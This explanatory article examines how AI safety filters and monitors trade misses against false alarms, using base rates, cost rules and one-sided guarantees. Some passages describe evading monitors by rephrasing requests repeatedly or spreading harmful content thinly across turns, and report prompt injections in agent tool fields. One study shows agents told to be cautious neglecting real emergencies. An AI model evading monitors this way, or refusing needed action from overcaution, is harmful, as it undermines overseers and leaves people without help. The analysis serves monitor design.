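# Choosing which error direction to guarantee in AI safety classifiers and monitors

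## The two errors a safety check can make

A safety check on an AI system classifies a case as safe or unsafe. The case may be a message to a chatbot, an action that a software agent is about to take, or a whole model awaiting release. The check can clear something dangerous, which is a miss, or flag something harmless, which is a false alarm. A statistical guarantee usually limits only one of these errors, so the check's designer has to choose which one.

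Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, run at least four kinds of check.

A refusal filter reads a user's request, and often the model's reply, and blocks what looks harmful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, has such filters for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller automated AI systems that watch for potentially harmful tasks during a conversation. When they block a request, a less capable model answers it instead.

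A runtime monitor follows an output or a chain of actions as it unfolds and can raise an alarm partway through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple design in which a second model scores the text at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. The operator can then stop the output, run a stronger check or bring in a person.

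A dangerous-capability evaluation, usually run before release, tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations among the sources for the company's risk assessments, along with outside research, expert consultation and monitoring after release.

A deployment gate is the rule for deciding, based on such findings, whether to release a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold only after sufficiently minimizing the associated risks.

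### Scores and thresholds

Most checks produce a score before they produce a verdict. The score is a number that rises with the apparent danger of the case, and the threshold is the score at which the check switches from clearing to flagging. (Some systems score safety instead of danger, as Schirmer and colleagues' monitor does, so their alarm sounds when the number drops. The logic is the same.) Since each case is in truth either safe or unsafe, there are four possible outcomes:

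| | The check flags it | The check clears it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe case** | Correct flag | Miss (false negative) |
| **Safe case** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct clearance |

"Positive" means unsafe, much as a positive medical test usually indicates disease. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the check clears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither shows how the cases are divided between the two rows. The base rate, which is the fraction of all cases that are unsafe before any check is run, measures that division.

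Moving a classifier's threshold without changing how it scores text reduces one error and increases the other. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect harmful text and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The classifier based on BERT, a small and fairly old language model, did best overall at a threshold of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, where its reported rates work out to 14 misses and 6 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.13, the lowest score of any harmful example in the test, eliminated the misses but raised the false alarms to 59. For the classifier based on GPT-2, another small model, lowering the threshold in the same way cut misses from 15 to 0 and raised false alarms from 25 to 83.

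Zero misses on 100 examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the threshold using those same examples. Elsewhere in the same dataset, Kezins and colleagues found prompts known to be harmful that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below even the lowered thresholds.

Improving a classifier's score can reduce false alarms without the increase in misses that comes from reducing them by moving the threshold alone. The third classifier in the study, based on the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, had no misses and only 3 false alarms at a single threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it. In the company's testing, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology queries to the weaker model and still generally caught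 the harmful ones.

A classifier with a good risk score can also make avoidable errors if its decision rule is badly placed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users, in a study commissioned by the firm ImproveIT Solutions. On English messages about gambling, the service's risk score ranked every harmful message above every harmless one, so some threshold would have separated the two groups without error on that sample. However, the service's recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful messages.

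### Certifying safety and flagging risk

Standard statistical tests treat two kinds of error unequally. The tester starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Rejecting it when it is true is a type I error, and keeping it when it is false is a type II error. The tester sets a maximum type I error rate in advance, often 5%. Criminal trials work similarly, in that the default is innocence and the high standard of proof limits wrongful convictions but lets some guilty defendants go.

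A safety check starts by assuming that a case is either safe or unsafe, and it limits the rate at which it wrongly abandons that assumption. A check that certifies safety assumes a case is unsafe until there is enough evidence to clear it, so it limits the rate of misses, which are unsafe cases that it clears. A check that flags risk assumes a case is safe until there is enough evidence to raise an alarm, so it limits the rate of false alarms.

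"False alarm" and "miss" are safer terms than "type I error" and "type II error", whose meanings swap if the default changes. Schirmer and colleagues take "safe" as their default and call a false alarm a type I error. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, instead defines a type I error as misclassifying a rare case, which is a miss if the rare cases are the harmful requests.

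The two defaults differ most visibly when there is little evidence. If users start sending a kind of request that the developer has almost no examples of, a check that certifies safety will block it, while a check that flags risk will let it through, given the same information. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter leans toward certifying. Anthropic writes that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get past it. The company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and can widen or narrow it by moving the filter's boundary. Choosing such a margin means preferring one error over the other, but a guarantee would also need a stated error rate and the conditions under which it holds.

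A system can guard mainly against misses at one stage and false alarms at another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a first classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but uses more computation. To keep misses down, the researchers set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from red-teaming, exercises in which testers try to break the safeguards. At that threshold, it sends about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. To keep false alarms down, they set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This makes sense because a false alarm from the first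 classifier uses some extra computation, whereas one from the second denies a user an answer.

### The same error rates at two base rates

Suppose a refusal filter with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and lets 50 pass. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 9% of the 10,940 flagged requests are harmful.

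A check with the same two rates might instead receive 1,000 cases of which half are unsafe, such as agent sessions that someone already had reason to suspect. It would flag 475 of the 500 unsafe cases and 5 of the 500 safe ones, so nearly every flag would be right. Most of its errors would be among the 520 cases it cleared, 25 of which (nearly 5%) would be unsafe.

| | 1,000,000 requests, 0.1% harmful | 1,000 cases, half unsafe |
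|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe and flagged | 950 | 475 |
| Unsafe and cleared (misses) | 50 | 25 |
| Safe and flagged (false alarms) | 9,990 | 5 |
| Safe and cleared | 989,010 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe share among cleared cases | 0.005% | 4.8% |

With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the last two rows follow from

share of flags that are right = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

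unsafe share among cleared cases = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

The miss rate and the unsafe share of cleared cases are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse in the second example because they happen to be close. If 900 of those 1,000 cases were unsafe, the miss rate would still be 5%, but the check would clear 45 unsafe cases and 99 safe ones, so nearly a third of the cleared cases would be unsafe.

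Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system because real intrusions are so rare. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, find the same problem in detectors that read the record of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One of their detectors ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time. But when attacks occur in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts are correct, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

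Abbasi and colleagues also show that a detector's false-alarm rate depends on how many of the harmless sessions resemble attacks. When they varied only this number, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The commercial service in Tuzhykov's study flagged 88.6% of harmful English messages and 1.3% of harmless ones. On test sets that were about half harmful, 96% to 100% of its flags were correct, depending on the category of harm. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same error rates would make 18% to 36% of flags correct in the three categories where the service raised any false alarms. It raised none in the other three, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English messages. Tuzhykov calculates that an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.2% would still be consistent with that result. At that rate, with 1% of messages harmful, only about a fifth of flags would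 be correct.

How rare harmful requests are depends on what one counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions by models, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world traffic. At that base rate, about 89% of the flags from the filter in the worked example would be correct. Requests for serious help with a weapon are presumably a small fraction of that 8%, so results for a filter aimed only at them would be close to those in the first column of the table.

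### What a bound on one error leaves open

A check that blocks everything has no misses, so it meets any ceiling on the miss rate, but it is useless. A check that ignores its input and flags 95% of cases at random clears 5% of the unsafe cases on average, so it meets a 5% ceiling on misses. The filter in the worked example meets the same ceiling, but its false-alarm rate is 1%, compared with 95% for the random check. Conversely, a check that clears everything never raises a false alarm but misses every unsafe case.

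Real systems come close to these extremes, so either error rate alone can make a model look good. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, asked a range of language models to review an agent's proposed actions and decide whether to carry them out, ask the user first, or refuse. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate of needless questions, at 3.7% of the actions that were fine to carry out, but it approved 57.8% of the actions that called for a question. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, erred the other way, with 81.1% needless questions and 15.6% wrongly approved.

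Overall error is a poor way to judge a check when harm is rare. Feng and colleagues describe it as the average of the two error rates, weighted by the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a check that clears everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, while the filter in the worked example, which catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests, is wrong about 1% of the time. The Neyman–Pearson approach, one alternative they review, treats the two errors separately. The designer caps the rate of the error that matters more, then looks for the check within that cap that makes the other error least often.

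## What decides which error to bound

Whether to limit misses or false alarms depends mostly on how much harm each error causes and how often each can happen. A designer who knows how harmful both errors are can calculate the best threshold. A cap on one error becomes useful when nobody can estimate the harm from one of them.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a particular case is harmful, given everything the check can observe about it. Let *c*_miss be the cost of clearing a harmful case and *c*_FA the cost of blocking a harmless one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Clearing the case then has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FA. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

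*p* × *c*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *c*_FA,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*_FA / (*c*_FA + *c*_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. Only the ratio of the two costs matters here, so the designer does not have to express either in money.

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for blocking a request is a 50% chance of harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The check should then block even a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

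The rule needs a true probability, and many scores that look like probabilities are not. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested fast models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The scores of one such model, Jev, differed from the observed frequency by an average of about 3 percentage points on a moderation dataset and 29 on a document-relevance dataset. The paper also set limits on the share of cleared cases that were unsafe, and simple ways of choosing a threshold, such as taking the score at face value, exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings. The strictest limit tested was 5%, fifty times the 0.1% in the example above. Telling a 0.05% chance of harm from a 0.2% chance would take thousands of labelled cases with similar scores.

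A score also carries the base rate of the data behind it. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that harmful cases and harmless cases each look the same as before and only the mix has changed. With *b* for the old base rate and *b*′ for the new one, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data that is half harmful and uses it on traffic that is 0.1% harmful. A score of 0.5 now corresponds to a 0.1% chance of harm. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, requests should be blocked at about that chance of harm, so the original threshold of 0.5 was about right. A designer who lowered the threshold to 0.001 without correcting for the change in the share of harmful requests would block requests with a one-in-a-million chance of being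 harmful.

### Capping an error instead of pricing it

The main reason to prefer the Neyman–Pearson approach to the cost rule is that assigning the two costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", as Feng and colleagues put it. They note that experts cannot easily supply these costs for diagnosing severe disease. One convention they mention sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common cases to rare ones. But this ignores how much harm a miss does. At a base rate of 0.1%, it makes a miss 999 times as costly as a false alarm whether the filter screens for weapons or for swearing.

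Capping one error still trades it off against the other, but the cap doesn't show how heavily each is weighted. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, note that for a fully known population each cap corresponds to one relative weighting of the two errors, but that knowing the cap does not reveal the weighting. The designer can estimate it from test results. When Kezins and colleagues lowered the threshold of their BERT classifier until it had no misses, they removed 14 misses per 100 harmful examples and added 53 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. With 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, that is about 3,800 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, so requiring zero misses from that classifier means treating a miss as at least 3,800 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting may be right, but the designer should probably calculate it before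 setting the requirement.

The cost rule suits frequent errors that the operator can price, such as card fraud or the computing cost of running a second classifier. A cap suits harms that nobody can price, and cases where someone outside the design team has to set the tolerance. A board or a regulator can debate and check a limit such as "no more than 5% of harmful requests get through". Fan and colleagues make a similar point about bank lending, where policy can guide the cap on missed defaults, and report that several loan companies already use the approach.

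The cap also has the advantage of not depending on the base rate. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) classified posts about strikes on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. Censors remove many posts about real strikes, so these posts look rarer than they are. Five standard methods that minimized overall error missed between two-thirds and all of the real strike posts. When the researchers capped the miss rate at 20%, the same methods missed 15% to 20%. AI developers have a similar problem if they do not know how many of their users are malicious, or if the number changes from week to week.

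### Severity and reversibility

The cost of a miss can vary between cases that pass through the same check. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. If the chance of fraud is 5%, the bank should therefore refuse the $10,000 payment but approve the $100 one.

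Whether anyone can undo the error matters as much as its size. If an agent proposes to delete a folder that has a backup and the monitor wrongly clears the action, someone loses a few minutes restoring it. If there is no backup, the deletion warrants a check that certifies safety. The usual reason for capping misses in filters on weapons requests is that nobody can recall instructions once they are out, while a wrongly refused user can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere. For a filter on swear words, a miss is about as mild and as easily corrected as a false alarm, so there is little reason to treat a message as unsafe by default.

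### The base rate

The filter in the earlier example has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the filter's 50 misses and 9,990 false alarms do as much harm as 59,990 false alarms. Without a filter, the harm would equal that of 1,000,000 false alarms.

Now suppose only one request in the million is harmful. Running no filter costs 1,000. Running the filter costs about 10,050, nearly all of it from the roughly 10,000 harmless requests it blocks. The filter is as accurate as before and a miss is just as bad, but the developer would do better to switch it off. The filter would be worth running at that base rate only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.1%, so false alarms are the error to limit first. A cap on misses alone would not reveal the problem, because the filter's miss rate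 is still 5%.

### What happens after the verdict

An error matters less if a later check can correct it, and the order of the checks determines which errors can be corrected. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage filter, the second classifier receives only the inputs that the first one flags, so it can correct the first classifier's false alarms but not its misses. That favors capping misses at the first stage.

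Other systems pass on the cases that a check clears. For example, one filter may block some requests outright, and a second may read the model's replies to the rest. The second filter can still catch a harmful request that the first one missed, but it never reviews the harmless requests that the first one blocked. That favors capping false alarms at the first stage. The designer also has to watch total false alarms across the layers, since each layer can add more. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a safeguard prompt that blocked no attacks but raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%.

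The quality of the fallback can reverse the choice of which error to bound, even when the classifier's score stays the same. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the health records system of an academic medical center. They trained a classifier to predict, before the model answered, whether the clinician would reject the answer with a "thumbs down". A rejection suggests a poor answer, but not necessarily a dangerous one. They then considered two uses for the prediction.

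If a flag makes the system withhold its answer, a false alarm deprives a clinician of something useful. The threshold chosen for this use was one at which 88% of flags were right. If a flag only triggers an extra safeguard, a false alarm does little harm, so the threshold chosen for that use caught 99% of the answers that clinicians rejected. The classifier was only moderately good at ranking queries, so it presumably reached 99% by flagging most of them, which would be intolerable if every flag meant no answer.

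The safer fallback for doubtful cases can differ between systems. Messoudi and Mansar consider automated systems that cannot refer these cases to a person. Their safety filter blocks a doubtful message, while their document filter keeps a doubtful document because discarding crucial evidence is the worse mistake there.

### Who bears each error

The two errors often harm different people. Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, quotes the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro on environmental rules. Shapiro argues that the burden falls on the people who are injured or killed when a regulator is too lax, while industry pays for unnecessary regulation when it is too strict. Shapiro considers the second outcome fairer.

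A miss by a weapons filter mainly harms people who never used the product, while a false alarm affects a customer, who may complain or leave. A developer that sets its own threshold therefore has an incentive to give misses too little weight, which is a reason for an outside body to cap the miss rate. This reason is weaker when the user is the one at risk, such as an adult who wants advice on climbing alone and understands the danger.

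The choice also depends on who produces the evidence. According to *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority, a company testing a medicine's efficacy has to reject the hypothesis that the drug does nothing, while a company testing a food's safety has to reject the hypothesis that there is an effect. Both defaults work against the applicant. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) explains how the default affects a company's incentives. A traditional test assumes that a pesticide is harmless, so a small, noisy study will tend to find no significant harm. If the company instead has to show that any harm is below a set limit, a small study will tend to fail, so the company has a reason to run a larger one.

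The same reasoning suggests certifying safety when developers test their own models, since a weak test should not help a model pass. It suggests capping the false-alarm rate when a platform uses a monitor's output to ban a user or report them to the police, because the platform is then making an accusation and should have to supply strong evidence.

### Whether labelled examples exist

Measuring a miss rate requires unsafe examples, which are usually much scarcer than the safe examples needed to measure a false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, a developer needs at least 299 harmful examples, even if the filter catches them all, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would catch all 299 just under 5% of the time. For a miss rate below 0.1%, the number is 2,995. Bounding the false-alarm rate at the same level and confidence takes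 just as many harmless examples, but a developer can gather those from a few minutes of ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of that traffic is harmful, finding 299 harmful requests would mean reading and labelling roughly 299,000 requests.

Labels of any kind can be scarce. At the medical center Unell and colleagues studied, clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions.

Developers can write harmful examples themselves or hire testers to do it, but the miss rate they measure applies only to those examples. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that as researchers made a filter more permissive, the share of harmful requests that got an answer stayed low across a wide range of thresholds on one standard test set, AdvBench, but rose substantially on another, XSTest-unsafe. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would have greatly underestimated how sensitive the filter was to its threshold.

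For a new kind of threat, there may be no realistic examples to test on. Without them, a designer who wants to cap misses because the harm is severe cannot support any figure for the miss rate. To stay honest, the designer can either guarantee only the false-alarm rate or block the whole category without claiming a miss rate, much as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

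This is part of a more general asymmetry, which the statistician Irwin Bross stated in the title of a 1985 paper, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. One successful attack proves that a filter can fail, but a filter that has blocked every attack so far could still fail on the next. Even showing that failures are rare takes hundreds or thousands of trials.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives an example from toxicology. An influential study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, gave each dose to about 50 female rats. If the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, a group of that size could not reveal it. There would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 developed cancer from the dose. Larger studies would help, but Douglas estimates that a two-year study with only 200 rats costs roughly $3 million.

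Even with a larger sample, a safety test that finds nothing may have missed a danger it was unable to detect. Senn (1993) discusses the same problem in clinical trials that aim to show that a new drug is equivalent to an existing one. A trial that finds a difference was clearly capable of finding one, but if it finds none, you cannot tell from the result alone whether the drugs are equivalent or the trial was unable to tell them apart. A safety tester can reduce this ambiguity by planting known dangers and confirming that the test detects them, though this shows only that the test works on dangers like those.

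### Value judgments inside the measurement

Douglas argues against having technical staff measure the error rates and leave the choice between them to someone else. Her argument uses inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects it has to decide how much evidence is enough. A researcher who uses the customary 5% significance level without thinking about it has still made that decision. When an error would harm people, the decision depends partly on how bad each error would be.

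She finds the same choice in data collection. Pathologists examined the liver slides from the dioxin study three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumors in the same tissue. In 1990, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all harmless. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

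People who label data for a safety filter have to decide whether borderline requests count as harmful. If they label the doubtful ones harmless, the measured miss rate falls even though the filter has not changed. The meaning of a 5% cap on misses therefore depends on how the labelling rules define harm, and those rules deserve as much scrutiny as the cap.

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* objects that Douglas and others who make this argument misdescribe what risk assessors do, because risk assessment is mainly estimation. An assessor can report how likely and how large a harm is, and leave others to decide whether to accept it. This reply works well for a report on a model's capabilities, which can give a range instead of a pass or fail. It helps less with a refusal filter, which has to answer or block within moments. Douglas's point about the slides also still mostly holds,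 because an estimate still depends on the choices people made when they labelled the data.

### The precautionary default and its costs

The argument for certifying safety by default comes largely from environmental policy. Adelman traces one version to the economist Talbot Page, who wrote in 1978 about toxic chemicals. Page argued that wrongly judging a chemical benign may cause a catastrophe that far outweighs its modest benefits, while wrongly judging it dangerous loses only those benefits. He objected that standard statistical tests nevertheless assume there is no harm and guard mainly against false alarms.

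Many environmentalists proposed to fix this by accepting weaker evidence of harm, for instance by raising the allowed false-alarm rate above 5%. Adelman replies that a looser standard will generally reduce misses but does not by itself determine how many remain, because that also depends on the size of the study and of the harm. He recommends reversing the default so that the test begins by assuming harm, which directly limits the rate of misses, the error that worries Page.

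Page's argument depends on the premise that a false alarm sacrifices only modest benefits. Critics of precaution deny that this is generally true, and some AI filters are clear counterexamples. A filter that blocks questions about a software flaw also blocks the engineer trying to repair it, and the delay gives attackers more time. A filter that blocks questions about drug doses may block a nurse, or a parent whose child has just swallowed something.

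*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested the premise in simulated emergency services. The agents could dispatch responders, send public alerts and look up citizens' records, and some of the messages they read contained attacks, such as an instruction to mark a real emergency as resolved. The researchers ran three models from 2025 with no added defense, then with the instruction "when in doubt, do not act; escalate".

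| | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, cautious | Emergencies not acted on, no defense | Emergencies not acted on, cautious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 44.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

Yusuf and colleagues also assigned a level of harm to each kind of failure and calculated the average. The cautious instruction raised average harm by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. They prove that extra caution increases total harm whenever the harm from emergencies it causes the agent to neglect outweighs the harm from attacks it prevents. This condition applies the cost rule to a whole policy instead of a single case.

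The harm figures depend on weights that the researchers chose, and the attacks rarely worked even without a defense, so there was little harm to prevent. The balance could be different against stronger attacks. Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating inaction as safe in every setting. Page's premise is more plausible when someone requests help with a biological weapon, because a wrongly refused user usually loses little and a missed request could kill many people.

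A designer can also apply the precautionary default to only some cases. Yusuf and colleagues tested a defense that combined instructions about untrusted text with a gate that sent a consequential action to a person only if the incoming text matched known signs of manipulation. Compared with no defense, average harm fell for two of the models and stayed the same for Sonnet, and no model neglected more emergencies. The weak point is the detector that decides which cases go to a person. The one attack that still succeeded, against Sonnet, used wording that matched none of the detector's patterns.

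## How a one-sided guarantee is specified

After choosing which error to cap, a developer has to state the cap in a form that other people can test. "At most 5% error" is too vague because it leaves open which rate the 5% limits, what counts as one case, which cases the limit covers, how confident the developer is that it holds, and who decides whether a case is unsafe. Changing any one of these can turn a pass into a fail, even if the classifier or monitor stays the same.

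### Which rate

"Error" can refer to at least three rates, where the vertical bar means "given that":

- the miss rate, P(cleared | unsafe)
- the false-alarm rate, P(flagged | safe)
- the unsafe share among cleared cases, P(unsafe | cleared)

A check can meet a 5% cap on its miss rate and fail the same cap on the unsafe share, as in the earlier example where 900 of 1,000 cases were unsafe. The unsafe share also depends on how many harmless cases the check clears. If 400 of 1,000 sessions are unsafe, a check with a 5% miss rate clears 20 of them. If it clears 300 of the 600 harmless sessions, 6.25% of the sessions it clears are unsafe. If it clears 594, the unsafe share falls to 3.3%, although the same 20 unsafe sessions get through.

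The share of cleared items that are unsafe is useful to someone who has to rely on a clearance. But when harm is rare, that share is low even for a filter that clears everything, so a cap on the miss rate (the share of unsafe items that the filter clears) makes more sense for public traffic.

Some guarantees limit yet another rate. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, study agents that act through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document so that the agent fills in the wrong recipient. The paper limits *V*, the share of all fields of a given type that an attacker has altered and the check has nevertheless allowed. Fields that nobody attacked count in the total, so

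*V* = *π* × *V*_att,

where *π* is the share of fields under attack and *V*_att is the same failure rate among attacked fields only. In the paper's test data, attackers went after 85% to 94% of the "target" fields, which set where an action goes, so *V* and *V*_att were close. If attackers in real use went after only 1% of target fields, a check that allowed every altered field would still meet a 1% cap on *V*. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that calibrating on attacked fields alone gives a limit on *V*_att, which does not depend on how common attacks are.

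### What counts as one case

A monitor may score every step an agent takes, but the user notices an interruption to the whole task. If each of *n* steps in a safe task has a false-alarm rate *p*, and the alarms are independent, the monitor flags the task with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) puts the probability of at least one error at 22.6% over 5 steps, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20 when the error rate per step, *p*, is 5%. To keep that probability at 5% over 10 steps, *p* would have to be about 0.5%.

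Alarms within a task are rarely independent, since an odd file name that sets off the monitor once will probably do so again. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one alarm during a task can be anywhere between the per-step rate *p* and *np*, which is 5% to 50% for the ten-step task. More data on single steps cannot narrow this range, so the tester has to count how many whole tasks set off an alarm.

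When one alarm is enough to catch a harmful task, the monitor is less likely to miss tasks that give it more chances to raise one. If *k* steps each give it an independent chance, and it misses each step with probability *m*, it misses the whole task with probability *m*ᵏ. For example, a monitor that misses half of such steps would miss only 12.5% of tasks that contain three of them.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a classifier for dangerous biology that read each turn of a conversation separately. It had detected 51.1% of the attacks after one turn and 97.8% after three. If each turn had an independent 51.1% chance of detection, the classifier would have detected 88.3% after three turns. It probably exceeded that rate because later turns were more openly harmful. One kind of attack opened with innocent-looking role-play and became detectable only when the harmful content appeared.

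Two checks can also miss the same examples. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a model family from 2026, reports that its biology monitor caught 87.7% of harmful examples from prompts, 89.7% from the model's replies, and 94.8% overall. If "overall" counts an example as caught when either the prompt or the reply was flagged, the overall rate would have been 98.7% if the misses were independent.

Counting whole conversations does not help against harm that looks innocent at every step. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* warns that a user could spread harmful content so thinly that no single turn crosses the threshold. A late alarm is also useless if the first answer already contained what the user wanted. In that situation an attacker needs only one miss, so repeated attempts improve their chances. If a filter has a 5% miss rate and the attempts are independent, someone who sends ten differently worded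 requests has a 40.1% chance of getting at least one through.

The unit should therefore follow from how the harm would happen. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer. On that view, the case to count is the person's whole effort, possibly across several conversations. Schirmer and colleagues count one output sequence. With *s*ₜ for the safety score at step *t* and *λ* for the threshold, their two rates are

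false-alarm rate = P(*s*ₜ < *λ* at some step | safe)

miss rate = P(*s*ₜ ≥ *λ* at every step | unsafe).

A limit on either rate covers the whole sequence, even if the steps are not independent, but it does not cover a user who keeps starting new conversations.

The unit also determines how much evidence a test provides. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents software that screens plans for editing the human genome. In testing, the software refused none of 288 legitimate plans. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 1.03% for 288 plans. But all 288 plans came from three templates. If the templates are the independent cases, the upper limit is 63.2%.

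### Which cases the limit covers

An error rate measured on one population may not hold on another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful text, missed 15% of the violations in a curated set and 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. It wrongly blocked 9% to 10% of the harmless cases in each set.

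OpenAI's 94.8% for GPT-5.6 was likewise measured on a particular test set, which the company deliberately made difficult by mixing borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples. The figure is not an estimate of how much misuse the monitor catches in ordinary use.

Even within one population, an average miss rate can hide failures in a rare and dangerous class. If 2% of the harmful requests in a test concern making a virus more transmissible, a filter could miss all of them and still meet a 5% cap on misses.

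Rahman and colleagues calculate how large the hidden failure rate can be. If fields of type *r* make up a share *p*ᵣ of all fields and the overall failure rate is at most *α*, the failure rate for type *r* can be as high as *α*/*p*ᵣ, which happens when all the failures fall on that type. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data, so a 1% overall limit allows a failure rate of about 8% among them.

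A developer who certifies only the overall failure rate but wants to guarantee *α* for type *r* has to hold the overall rate to *α* × *p*ᵣ, or 0.12% in this example. To prove this, Rahman and colleagues construct two datasets with identical scores and the same overall failure rate. The failures are all in a low-risk field, such as an email's body, in one dataset and all in a high-risk field, such as its recipient, in the other. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell the two apart, so the overall limit has to be strict enough for the worse one.

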